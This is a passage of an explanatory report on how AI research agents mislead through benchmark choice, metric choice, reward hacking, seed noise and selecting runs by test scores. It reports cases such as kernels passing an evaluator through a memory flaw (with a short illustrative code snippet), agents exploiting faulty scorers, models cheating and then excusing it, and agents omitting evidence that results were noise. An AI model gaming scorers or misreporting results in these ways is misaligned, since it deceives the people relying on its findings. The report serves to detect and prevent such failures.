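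An ordinary search algorithm may be better than an agent at tuning a fixed set of numerical settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) gave nine tuning methods the same 24 hours of GPU time, with three seeds each, and the classical algorithms beat the language-model agents. The test used small and mid-sized language models, so stronger ones might do better. Still, a lack of agent time doesn't justify leaving a baseline untuned, because a search algorithm can tune it.

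## Choosing benchmarks and metrics, and shortcuts to a high score

Even a well-tuned baseline doesn't make a comparison meaningful if the agent scores both methods on the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier for a disease that affects 5% of its patients, and asks an agent to report recall, the share of sick patients that the classifier finds. The agent can go wrong in three separate ways:

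- It tests on a dataset so easy that every method scores 98%. This is an unsuitable benchmark (a benchmark is a dataset or task with a fixed scoring rule).
- It reports accuracy instead of recall, without giving a reason. A program that calls every patient healthy has an accuracy of 95% and a recall of zero.
- It finds the correct answers in a file beside the scoring script and copies them into its predictions. This is a metric shortcut.

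An unsuitable benchmark requires a new experiment. If the agent reported the wrong metric, anyone with the saved predictions can compute the right one. A score obtained through a shortcut does not measure how well the method works, and correcting it requires running the method again under a sound evaluation.

### Which benchmarks agents pick

Luo and colleagues tested benchmark choice with 20 datasets, all versions of their artificial symbol task, ranging from easy to extremely hard. The hard versions had more complicated hidden rules, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. The agents had to choose four datasets to evaluate their method on. For each dataset, they saw only a random five-letter code in place of its name and a best earlier score, which was higher for the easier datasets. The order of the list changed on every run.

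Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. Random selection would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. The rate was still 79.6% when the researchers removed the earlier scores from the prompt, so the scores had little effect on the choice.

Because the researchers had shuffled the list, picking the first datasets on it gave Agent Laboratory a fair mix of easy and hard ones. Real lists are seldom in random order. If a user puts the oldest or easiest benchmarks first, the agent will test on those, and its paper may present them as carefully chosen.

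The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently. Its choices were spread fairly evenly over the difficulty levels until it saw the earlier scores:

| Difficulty | Share of choices, no earlier scores shown | Share of choices, earlier scores shown | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 47.1% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
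| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | −7.4 |

The system may have taken a high earlier score as a sign of a reliable benchmark, or it may have preferred datasets on which high scores looked attainable. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the resulting experiments are less informative, because when the best earlier method scores 97%, a new one can gain at most three points, and a good idea may look much like a mediocre one.

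Luo and colleagues found no sign that the agents favoured datasets on which their own methods did well. But the agents chose datasets before running anything, so the test couldn't show whether they would drop one after a disappointing result. The AI Scientist figures also come from a minority of its research plans. The prompt always asked for a benchmark, but only 350 of 1,000 plans named one when earlier scores were shown, and 308 when they weren't.

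### Which metrics agents report

For the metric test, the researchers used the two weighted accuracies described earlier, which they had designed so that nobody had a reason to prefer either one. The formula for the first is as follows, and the second counts colours instead of shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = (distinct shapes summed over the correct rows) / (distinct shapes summed over all rows)

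Suppose one row has four shapes and one colour, and another has one shape and four colours. A classifier that gets only the first row right has a plain accuracy of 50%, a shape-weighted accuracy of 80% (4/5) and a colour-weighted accuracy of 20% (1/5).

Luo and colleagues then made the two scores disagree. In half the runs, they flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows with four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. In the other half, they did the same to rows with four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. An agent looking for the best number would report only the score that had fallen less. They also varied which metric the prompt listed first, and ran each combination ten times.

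| System | Metric listed first | Score lowered more | Runs reporting only shape-weighted | Runs reporting both | Runs reporting neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 2 | 5 | 3 |
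| AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Neither system reported the colour-weighted score alone, even when it was the higher one. When the shape metric was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was lower. According to its logs, it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric was listed first, three of its runs reported only the higher score, but with ten runs per condition, that could be chance. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

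The AI Scientist ignored both requested metrics in 16 of 40 runs and reported others, such as the F1 score, metrics it devised or the training loss. Training loss only measures how well a model fits its training data, so it can't replace a test score.

An arbitrary choice of metric doesn't prove bad faith, but it still determines which results the reader sees. If a plan written before the first result names the main metric and gives a reason for it, a later change will be visible. When two metrics are equally defensible, the paper should report both.

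These errors are hard to recognise from a paper alone. The Gemini-based reviewer that Luo and colleagues built judged whether a project misused metrics with 49% accuracy when given only the paper, and 73.5% when also given the code and logs. For unsuitable benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5%, but it still wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects. Even with the logs, deciding whether a benchmark suits a question takes some judgement.

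### How a metric shortcut works

Every automatic score stands in for something harder to measure. The program that computes it checks some things and leaves others unchecked, and an agent that can run many experiments has many chances to find the gaps. Researchers usually call exploiting these gaps reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for models that learn unintended ways to earn a high reward in training. It also warns evaluators about loopholes in the tasks they use to test finished models.

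*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with built-in, natural opportunities to cheat. An agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with a function used in scoring. All three shortcuts are available in ordinary research code, where the data, method and scoring script often sit in one folder that the agent can edit.

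Research-engineering tasks allow similar shortcuts. The evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment of its benchmark RE-Bench instead of doing the intended work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a replication on the most exploitable task, which asks for a faster version of a program that fine-tunes a language model. An agent can remove wasted computation, or it can skip the training and load a finished model from disk. Skipping the training scores better if only runtime is measured.

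Asking an agent for honest work may not stop it from cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test in which METR ruled out shortcuts in the prompt and explained that researchers would adopt the resulting code. The listed rate of cheating was still 70%.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known early case in automated research came from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics processor. The system then used evolutionary search to look for faster kernels. Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

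The search had to measure how long each kernel took and whether its output was correct. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysis also failed to confirm the claimed speed-ups, and Sakana acknowledged the problem within days.

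A simplified evaluator shows how a memory flaw can let a kernel pass without computing anything:

```python
expected = a @ b                     # the correct answer
answer = expected.clone()            # a copy for the check
del expected                         # release the original's memory
out = torch.empty_like(answer)       # often gets that same memory back
kernel(a, b, out)                    # writes nothing
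assert torch.allclose(out, answer)   # passes
```

`torch.empty_like` reserves memory without clearing it, so `out` may still hold the correct answer from the first line. A kernel that does nothing can then pass the check. Because it is also very fast, a search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will keep it, even if no model planned the exploit. Filling `out` with invalid values before the kernel runs prevents this.

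### Four incidents in Infinity Machine

Newer agents find such holes quickly. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system in which agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 work on a scored problem for up to about an hour at a time, and later agents build on the best solutions. Over six days in October 2026 it improved on several published results in quantum information. Agents also exploited a faulty scorer four times, usually within a single round of the search:

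- **Smallest adding network.** The task was to build a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with as few parameters as possible. An agent got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the weights into the program as Python constants, which the counter ignored. A strict count gave five.
- **Quantum error-correcting code.** The scorer gave partial credit to codes that almost satisfied the required equations. An unconfirmed code of size 25 therefore outscored a valid one of size 24, although it didn't meet the equations. Ganesan restricted partial credit to much smaller errors.
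- **Planet search, first scorer.** Agents looked for transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it, in data from the TESS space telescope. They submitted "transits" that were 500% to 1,200% deep, along with sudden steps in brightness and about 90 pairs of stars that eclipse each other.
- **Planet search, second scorer.** The revised scorer put no cap on credit for dips seen only once or twice. An agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits", then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. Ganesan now requires at least three dips.

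These incidents inflated the overall results. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their starting solution, but eight of those owed some or all of the gain to a faulty scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Taking the scores at face value would have overstated the number of real improvements by about a quarter.

Agents disclosed two of the four exploits themselves. They listed the one with the Python constants under "review risk" in their final message, and they stated the plan for the other outright in the notebook entry on single dips. Ganesan recommends reading agents' notes as a low-effort way to find shortcuts. Thaman's results support this. According to MIRI, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes, but not in the other 28%.

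Asking the agent afterwards is less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when questioned, the models called this wrong less than half the time.

Ganesan credits the reliability of the remaining results to a private score that the agents never saw and to tests of each scorer on known good and bad solutions. Private data reveal when a solution fits only the visible examples, but they can't correct a faulty scoring rule. For example, a counter that ignores Python constants will still ignore them when the network has to add different numbers.

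A scorer can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one fully autonomous run, an agent wrote its own scorer for sorting networks, which sort a list with a fixed sequence of comparisons, and entered the score range backwards, so worse networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. An audit by a second agent and a blind check by a third both missed the mistake. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, but the system would have treated one as worse and left it out of the report. Scoring two known solutions, one better than the other, would have revealed the error.

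### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from both sources.

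| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

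These rates don't carry over directly to research. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts that as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, but it has little in common with inflating an experimental result. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, and a well-isolated experiment may not.

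On the other hand, a low rate of cheating per run is less reassuring when a research system launches many runs and keeps the one with the highest score. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated independently in 0.8% of runs, the chance of at least one such run among 104, the number in Ganesan's study, would be about 57%. A successful shortcut tends to produce a very high score, so the run that used it is the most likely to reach the paper.

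Any measured rate of cheating also depends on how well the evaluators detect it. UK AISI uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases.

### How a shortcut shows

The clearest sign of a faulty result is that it exceeds a physical limit. A planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light, so a measured transit depth of 500% must come from a fault in the data. Similarly, a kernel that adds two 1 GB arrays and stores the sum must move 3 GB through memory, which takes at least a millisecond on a processor that can move 3,000 GB per second. If the evaluator reports 0.05 milliseconds, either the kernel didn't do the work or the timer didn't measure all of it.

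Noise in the data also limits how well a model can score. If repeated laboratory measurements of one compound's solubility have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, a model that predicts the true value perfectly will have a root mean squared error of about 0.5 against single measurements. An error of 0.2 on a large test set therefore points to leakage, a shortcut or different data. Similarly, The AI Scientist's perfect scores on randomly mislabelled rows revealed that the data had changed.

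Agents can beat published records legitimately, as Ganesan's agent did, so a new best score is a reason to check the evaluation, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

Many shortcuts produce scores within every known limit, but a second metric may expose them. It should measure the same ability without being open to the same loophole. For a faster training script, it could be the finished model's error on new text and the amount of computation performed. For a smaller network, it could be a count of every constant that affects the output. A real improvement may shrink under the second metric, but it shouldn't disappear without an explanation.

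The most thorough check is to have someone else rewrite the evaluator from the task description, without seeing the original, and score the saved solution again. Ganesan's autonomous mode gives this job to a fresh agent, which first tests its program on its own test cases. If the two evaluators disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may follow the same flawed description. The sorting network passed this check because both programs found it valid and counted the same number of comparisons, but the check did not cover whether fewer comparisons were better.

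In programming tasks, reading the code may be a better way to detect shortcuts than adding tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. It compared three detectors: tests the agents hadn't seen, a language model that judged the solution, and a program that looked for edits to the test files. The language model judge worked very well on clear cases, and the unseen tests added little. Ambiguous cases, such as a constant that might be a legitimate setting or a smuggled weight, still need a written rule about what counts as a shortcut.

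## Repeating runs: seeds, variance and differences that are only noise

Two runs of the same training script with different seeds usually end with different scores. If a new method beats its baseline by less than scores vary between seeds, the result is little evidence that the method is better, even when the data, code and metric are sound.

### Where the variation comes from

Running several seeds shows how much a score depends on the network's starting weights and, usually, on the order of its training rows. Other sources of chance don't change with the seed.

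| Source of chance | Do more seeds cover it? | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Several seeds |
| Order of the training rows | Only if the seed controls it | Several seeds, after checking the code |
| Which rows went into the training and test sets | Only if each seed draws a new split | Several random splits |
| Which items happen to be in the test set | No | More test items |
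| Sampling of a language model's answers | Only if each repeat generates new answers | Several answers per question |
| How the agent coded the idea | No | Several independent programs |
| The agent's decisions during the project | No | Repeating the whole agent run |

Repeating a run with different seeds may capture only a minor source of variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random starting weights contribute a small part of the variation in deep-learning scores, much less than the choice of data split. Ten seeds on one fixed split can therefore make a result look more precise than it is.

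An idea's score also depends on how the agent codes it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had language models write many programs for the same described ideas, on 31 classification tasks. Faithful programs for one idea typically differed by about one point of accuracy. Yet between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. An agent that reran one of these programs would see no variation and could wrongly conclude that the idea itself was reliable.

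They give the variance of an idea's average score as

variance = σ_M² / J + σ_R² / (J × K)

where J is the number of programs, K the number of seeds per program, σ_M the standard deviation between programs and σ_R the standard deviation between seeds. Suppose σ_M is 1.0 points and σ_R is 0.4. Ten seeds of one program leave the average uncertain by 1.0 points, while one seed of each of ten programs leaves it uncertain by 0.34.

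The results of whole projects also vary. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same astronomy benchmark four times, its scores differed from the published one by +0.8, +0.5, +0.9 and −0.3%. Each of the three positive runs would, on its own, have supported a paper claiming an improvement, but the average of all four is not clearly different from zero.

### How large a gain has to be

Suppose that runs of a method vary with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.6 points, so that about two thirds of them land within 0.6 points of the average. If the baseline varies just as much and the agent runs each method once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

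√(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85 points

A one-point gain could then easily be noise. If the two methods were equally good, about 24% of comparisons using one run of each would still show a gap of at least one point in either direction (p ≈ 0.24). If the new method really is one point better, it will still score below the baseline in about 12% of such comparisons.

The number of seeds needed per method is roughly

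n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of size Δ. For σ = 0.6 and Δ = 1, the formula gives 5.6, so about six seeds per method. (Seven is safer, because the agent has to estimate σ from the same few runs.) Halving Δ to half a point raises the number to 23.

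A confidence interval gives similar information for completed runs. The five runs of the shape-counting network described earlier averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.86, so the standard error of that average is 0.86/√5, or 0.39. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from 93.9% to 96.1%. The text classifier's 95.14% is near the middle of that interval, so the runs don't show which method is better.

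Some effects are large enough to see without many repeats. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of a small language model, in which the standard deviation between seeds was 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the depth setting improved the score by about nine standard deviations, and halving the batch size by about three. With one run of each version, the first gain would be obvious and the second would barely pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Most changes an agent tries have smaller effects. The same paper cites a study with 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimates that a one-seed check would accept about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

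### Too few test items

A finite test set adds an error of its own. For an accuracy p measured on m items, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / m)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling test items is 1.45 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.46 with 10,000. Running more seeds does little to reduce it, because every seed is tested on the same items. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) therefore treats this error separately from the variation between seeds.

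When two methods are tested on the same items, part of the error cancels, and the comparison depends on the items where their results differ. In one example from Ning and colleagues, twelve programs for the same idea scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on 160 items. The gap, which could be mistaken for a modest improvement, is only two items, and a test on the paired answers gives p = 0.50.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculates how precisely it could compare two game-playing networks, one with memory and one without. With its three pilot seeds, the study could have detected only a gap of about 20 percentage points or more. With 64 test maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate the success rate of the network without memory to within five points. The number of seeds needed also depends on the measure. The study would need 93 seeds to detect a ten-point difference in how often the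 networks "acquire" a task, which is judged yes or no for each run.

Experiments on language models often use small test sets. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 exam questions. If it answers each question once, its score varies with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Averaging sixteen answers per question would reduce that to about two points, but the average would still measure performance on only those 30 questions.

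### What agents do with noisy results

Zhang and colleagues judged 58 of their 117 agent-written papers underpowered. The share was 56% for topics that needed a GPU and 40% for the rest. They don't count single-seed papers separately from those that were underpowered for other reasons. Ding and colleagues say single seeds and missing variance estimates are widespread in agent-produced studies.

The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' test may have contributed to the problem. They tell agents to "use a fixed random seed for reproducibility", and to use the same one for the method and all baselines. A fixed seed helps others reproduce a result, but a single seed can't show how much the result would vary across seeds. The sample result file in the instructions lists a mean and a standard deviation beside a single seed, 42, so an agent that follows this template has to calculate the standard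 deviation over something other than seeds.

An error bar computed over the wrong unit can be misleadingly small. If an agent trains one model that scores 70% on 10,000 items, it can correctly compute an interval of ±0.9 points from the test items, but that interval describes only how this one model would do on other items. If training runs vary by 0.6 points, an interval for the method would be roughly ±1.5. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the project reran one recipe with different seeds, the variation from training was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted.

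*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misread their results by comparing what they wrote after each experiment with the logged outcome. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements had beaten the best result so far in the run. Rerunning an unchanged configuration moved the score by more than most of the agents' changes did. As a result, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real.

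On chip-design tasks, the share of real improvements was 29%, about the same as the 31% among experiments on which the agent gave no verdict. Noise may not be the main cause there, because a hidden grader scored the designs and the agents had to guess their scores.

In *PACE* (2026), small language-model agents modified themselves and kept every change that seemed to help. They made 13 to 21 changes per run, and a check without random sampling found that 72% to 100% of these were not improvements. The smallest agent, with half a billion parameters, lost about five points of accuracy through its unjustified changes. With a statistical test before each change, the agents made fewer than one per run. The tests clearly stop agents from accepting changes that only appear to help because of noise, but these results are weaker evidence that the tests accept real improvements.

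An agent can also produce a false finding by choosing when to stop. Suppose it compares two equally good methods one pair of runs at a time and stops as soon as its own method is ahead on average. It will get a favourable result within five pairs about 75% of the time. Requiring p < 0.05 before stopping helps, but checking after each of five equal batches of data still raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company run product tests. It reports that sessions are now audited for proposals to extend a test after seeing its results, and that in a number of sessions the agent had recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings.

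*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable analyses in one setting but made such selections in up to 100% of their analyses in another. An agent that refuses in one test may therefore not refuse in another.

### From 99.31 to 99.42

According to one AutoSOTA report, twelve rounds of optimisation raised an AUROC from 99.31 to 99.42. AUROC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Shen and colleagues reran the official evaluation during their audit and got 99.42 again.

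The rerun shows that the code produces the reported number, but not that the modified code is better than the original, because repeating the same evaluation can also repeat any luck in the score. Testing the gain would require running both versions with several new seeds. Detecting a gain of 0.11 points with 80% power takes about 4 runs of each version if the standard deviation between runs is 0.05 points, 13 if it is 0.1, and 52 if it is 0.2.

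Running twelve rounds also makes a small gain more likely to occur by chance. If none of the changes had any effect and scores had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, the best of twelve runs would, on average, score 0.11 points above a typical run.

Li and colleagues required only that the modified code score higher than the measured baseline, by any margin. Of the 105 improvements they list, 23 are below 1% and the smallest is 0.02%. The list gives one percentage per paper, with no measure of spread. Some of these small gains may be real. If a method has no randomness, even a tiny difference on a fixed benchmark is repeatable, although it may not carry over to new data. But readers can't tell those cases from lucky runs using the list.

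### Explaining differences that may not exist

A paper is more persuasive when it gives a reason for its result, and language models can supply a reason for almost any result. If a new component changes the score by 0.4 points purely by chance, an agent can write that the component "captures long-range structure" if the score rose, or just as easily blame overfitting if it fell.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that had evidence its result might be noise but left this out of its main claim. The agent was testing whether adding embeddings changed a model's results. It also ran planned checks with scrambled embeddings and other random seeds, which changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify its claim, but it presented the gain in the draft abstract without applying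 the rule. After a reviewer objected, the agent wrote that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

An agent may even defend an explanation that its own data contradict. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) reports examples from the particle-physics experiment mentioned earlier, where agents had to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light. The agent's reason was false or overgeneralised in 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini models. In another Gemini attempt, the result failed as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, argued that arrival times are always more spread out for electrons, but its own data showed the opposite at two of the three distances it tested.

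In three of the Opus attempts, the agents measured how much of each event's light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of its duration. They found a higher share for electrons at 10 metres and wrongly attributed it to a compact burst of particles. The share was higher because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons stretched the events' duration. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, the difference disappeared.

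These differences at 10 metres were not noise, so the study doesn't measure how often agents explain random results. But it shows that a confident physical explanation is poor evidence that an agent has checked its data. The same agents could sometimes recognise noise. When Eulig gave them the correct measure, all five Opus agents pointed out that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where each event had only about four photons. Even with about 500 events per particle pooled, the two averages at that distance were 0.428 and 0.418, within one standard error of each other. Eulig's remedy there is to simulate more events rather than look for another mechanism.

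A single bad run can also lead to a false explanation. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training models to operate a computer, took a score of 0 out of 14 from one run as evidence of a limit on what the training could repair. Success rates across five seeds of the same training then ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, and the paper withdrew the claim.

Before explaining a difference, an agent should check that it persists with fresh seeds. It can then test the explanation by using it to predict the result in a setting it hasn't used. Eulig's version of this test needs at most one more simulation, and in the cases described, the data that contradicted the explanation were already in the agent's files.

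### What repeats cost

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. If each run takes four GPU-hours, the most AutoSOTA allowed for one replication, comparing two methods with seven runs each takes 56 GPU-hours.

However, limited computing power doesn't explain every underpowered paper. Zhang and colleagues repeated their GPU topics with Codex on eight more powerful processors, and the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Kimi Code, which had the highest share of underpowered papers, spent 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code.

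A pilot can show how many runs a comparison needs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten seeds, estimating the standard deviation of the difference, and computing the number of runs from that. With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, compared with about 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten. If full runs take too much compute, the agent can use a smaller model or dataset for the pilot, though the noise may differ at full size.

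Pairing the seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. The agent runs both methods with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and analyses the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of each difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.85 to 0.6, and five or six pairs can detect a one-point gain. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing doesn't help if the scores are uncorrelated and makes the comparison less precise if they are negatively correlated. Pairing should help most when the two programs are nearly identical, as in an ablation.

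A harness can also reserve repeat runs for close results. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes one that accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately and runs a second seed only for smaller gains. This takes little extra compute but is fairly lenient. If the current best score comes from one typical run, a useless change would still pass about a third of the time, compared with half the time without the check. The harness in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) is stricter. It measures the noise of a fixed baseline before crediting any gain, then reruns the best configuration with new seeds and accepts the improvement only if it exceeds the noise by a set margin.

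Testing fewer variants leaves more runs for the comparisons that matter. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points, 60 runs could cover 20 variants with three seeds each, or four variants with 15 seeds each. With three seeds, the agent can reliably detect a difference between two variants only if it is at least about 1.4 points. With 15 seeds, that minimum falls to about 0.6 points. Testing 20 variants that have no real effect, independently and at the 5% level, also gives a 64% chance of at least one false positive, unless the agent tightens the threshold.

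Ning and colleagues calculate that, to judge an idea, it is usually better to write more programs and run each one once than to run each with several seeds. A second seed per program is worthwhile only if writing a program uses roughly ten times as much of the budget as running a seed.

If an experiment is too large to repeat, the paper can report it as a single run and not conclude which method is better. *SERA* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, recommends treating a gain as preliminary if it is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. A one-point gain with a standard deviation of 0.6 would therefore be preliminary. So would many published gains for coding agents, which the study found to be within one standard deviation.

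## Choosing which runs to report

Repeated runs show how much a score varies, but they also give an agent more scores to choose from. If an agent launches 20 runs and reports only the highest score, the method looks better than it is, even if every run was sound and that score matches the log.

### The best of several equal runs

Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good. Both average 85.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. One run of the new method will land near 85.0%, but the highest of several runs will usually land above it. The highest score stays below some value x only if every run does. If one run falls below x with probability F(x), the highest of n independent runs does so with probability F(x)ⁿ. For normally distributed scores, this gives the following results:

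| Runs | Average lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Lead in points (standard deviation 0.6) | Chance that the best run is at least one point above the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 62% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 99% |

The best of 20 runs therefore looks about 1.1 points better than the baseline's average by luck alone. Most of this false gain comes from the first few extra runs. The best of five runs already looks 0.7 points better, and going from 20 runs to 100 adds only 0.4.

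In a real search the variants differ somewhat in quality, so part of the winner's lead can be real. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation τ, and luck varies with standard deviation σ, the real share of the lead is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ = 0.3 points and seed noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.6 points, the best of 20 variants scores about 1.25 points above the average variant, but only 0.25 points of that lead would remain in a rerun with new seeds.

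Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the false gain larger. Suppose the agent tests on four datasets and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the others. If it picks the single run with the best average over all four, luck adds about 0.56 points to that average. If it picks the best run for each dataset, luck adds the full 1.12 points, and the four scores in the results table may come from different runs, so no single model may have achieved them all.

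### The inversion test

In an ordinary project, the run with the best validation score often has the best test score too, so the final choice doesn't reveal which score decided it. Luo and colleagues separated the two by reversing the test scores:

1. For both Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, they collected 20 research projects with a log of every trial, including its plan, code and scores.
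2. From each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), on training, validation and test data. These formed the control set.
3. They made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that candidate 1 had the worst test score and candidate 5 the best. The training and validation scores stayed as they were.
4. They gave each set ten times to the part of the system that picks the best candidate, which makes 200 trials per condition.

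A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions, apart from chance. Neither system did.

| Candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
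| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the control condition, but chose it in almost half the trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted less and still chose candidate 1 most often. This may be because Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, while the AI Scientist compares all five at once, which makes a high test score stand out.

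Agents can select runs by their test scores because the selection step often has access to those scores. In Agent Laboratory, a scoring function runs after each experiment and receives the plan, the code and all the results, often including the test score. The system then builds its next attempt on the candidate that this function scored highest. The AI Scientist makes a similar choice each time it decides which branch of its search to develop or report. Test scores can therefore influence every round of the project as well as the final choice, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

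The reversed sets are somewhat artificial. A candidate with the best validation score and the worst test score looks like the product of a bug, and a careful researcher might reject it too. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they are not fully independent. The test shows which candidate the systems prefer, but it doesn't measure how much this preference inflates the results in their papers.

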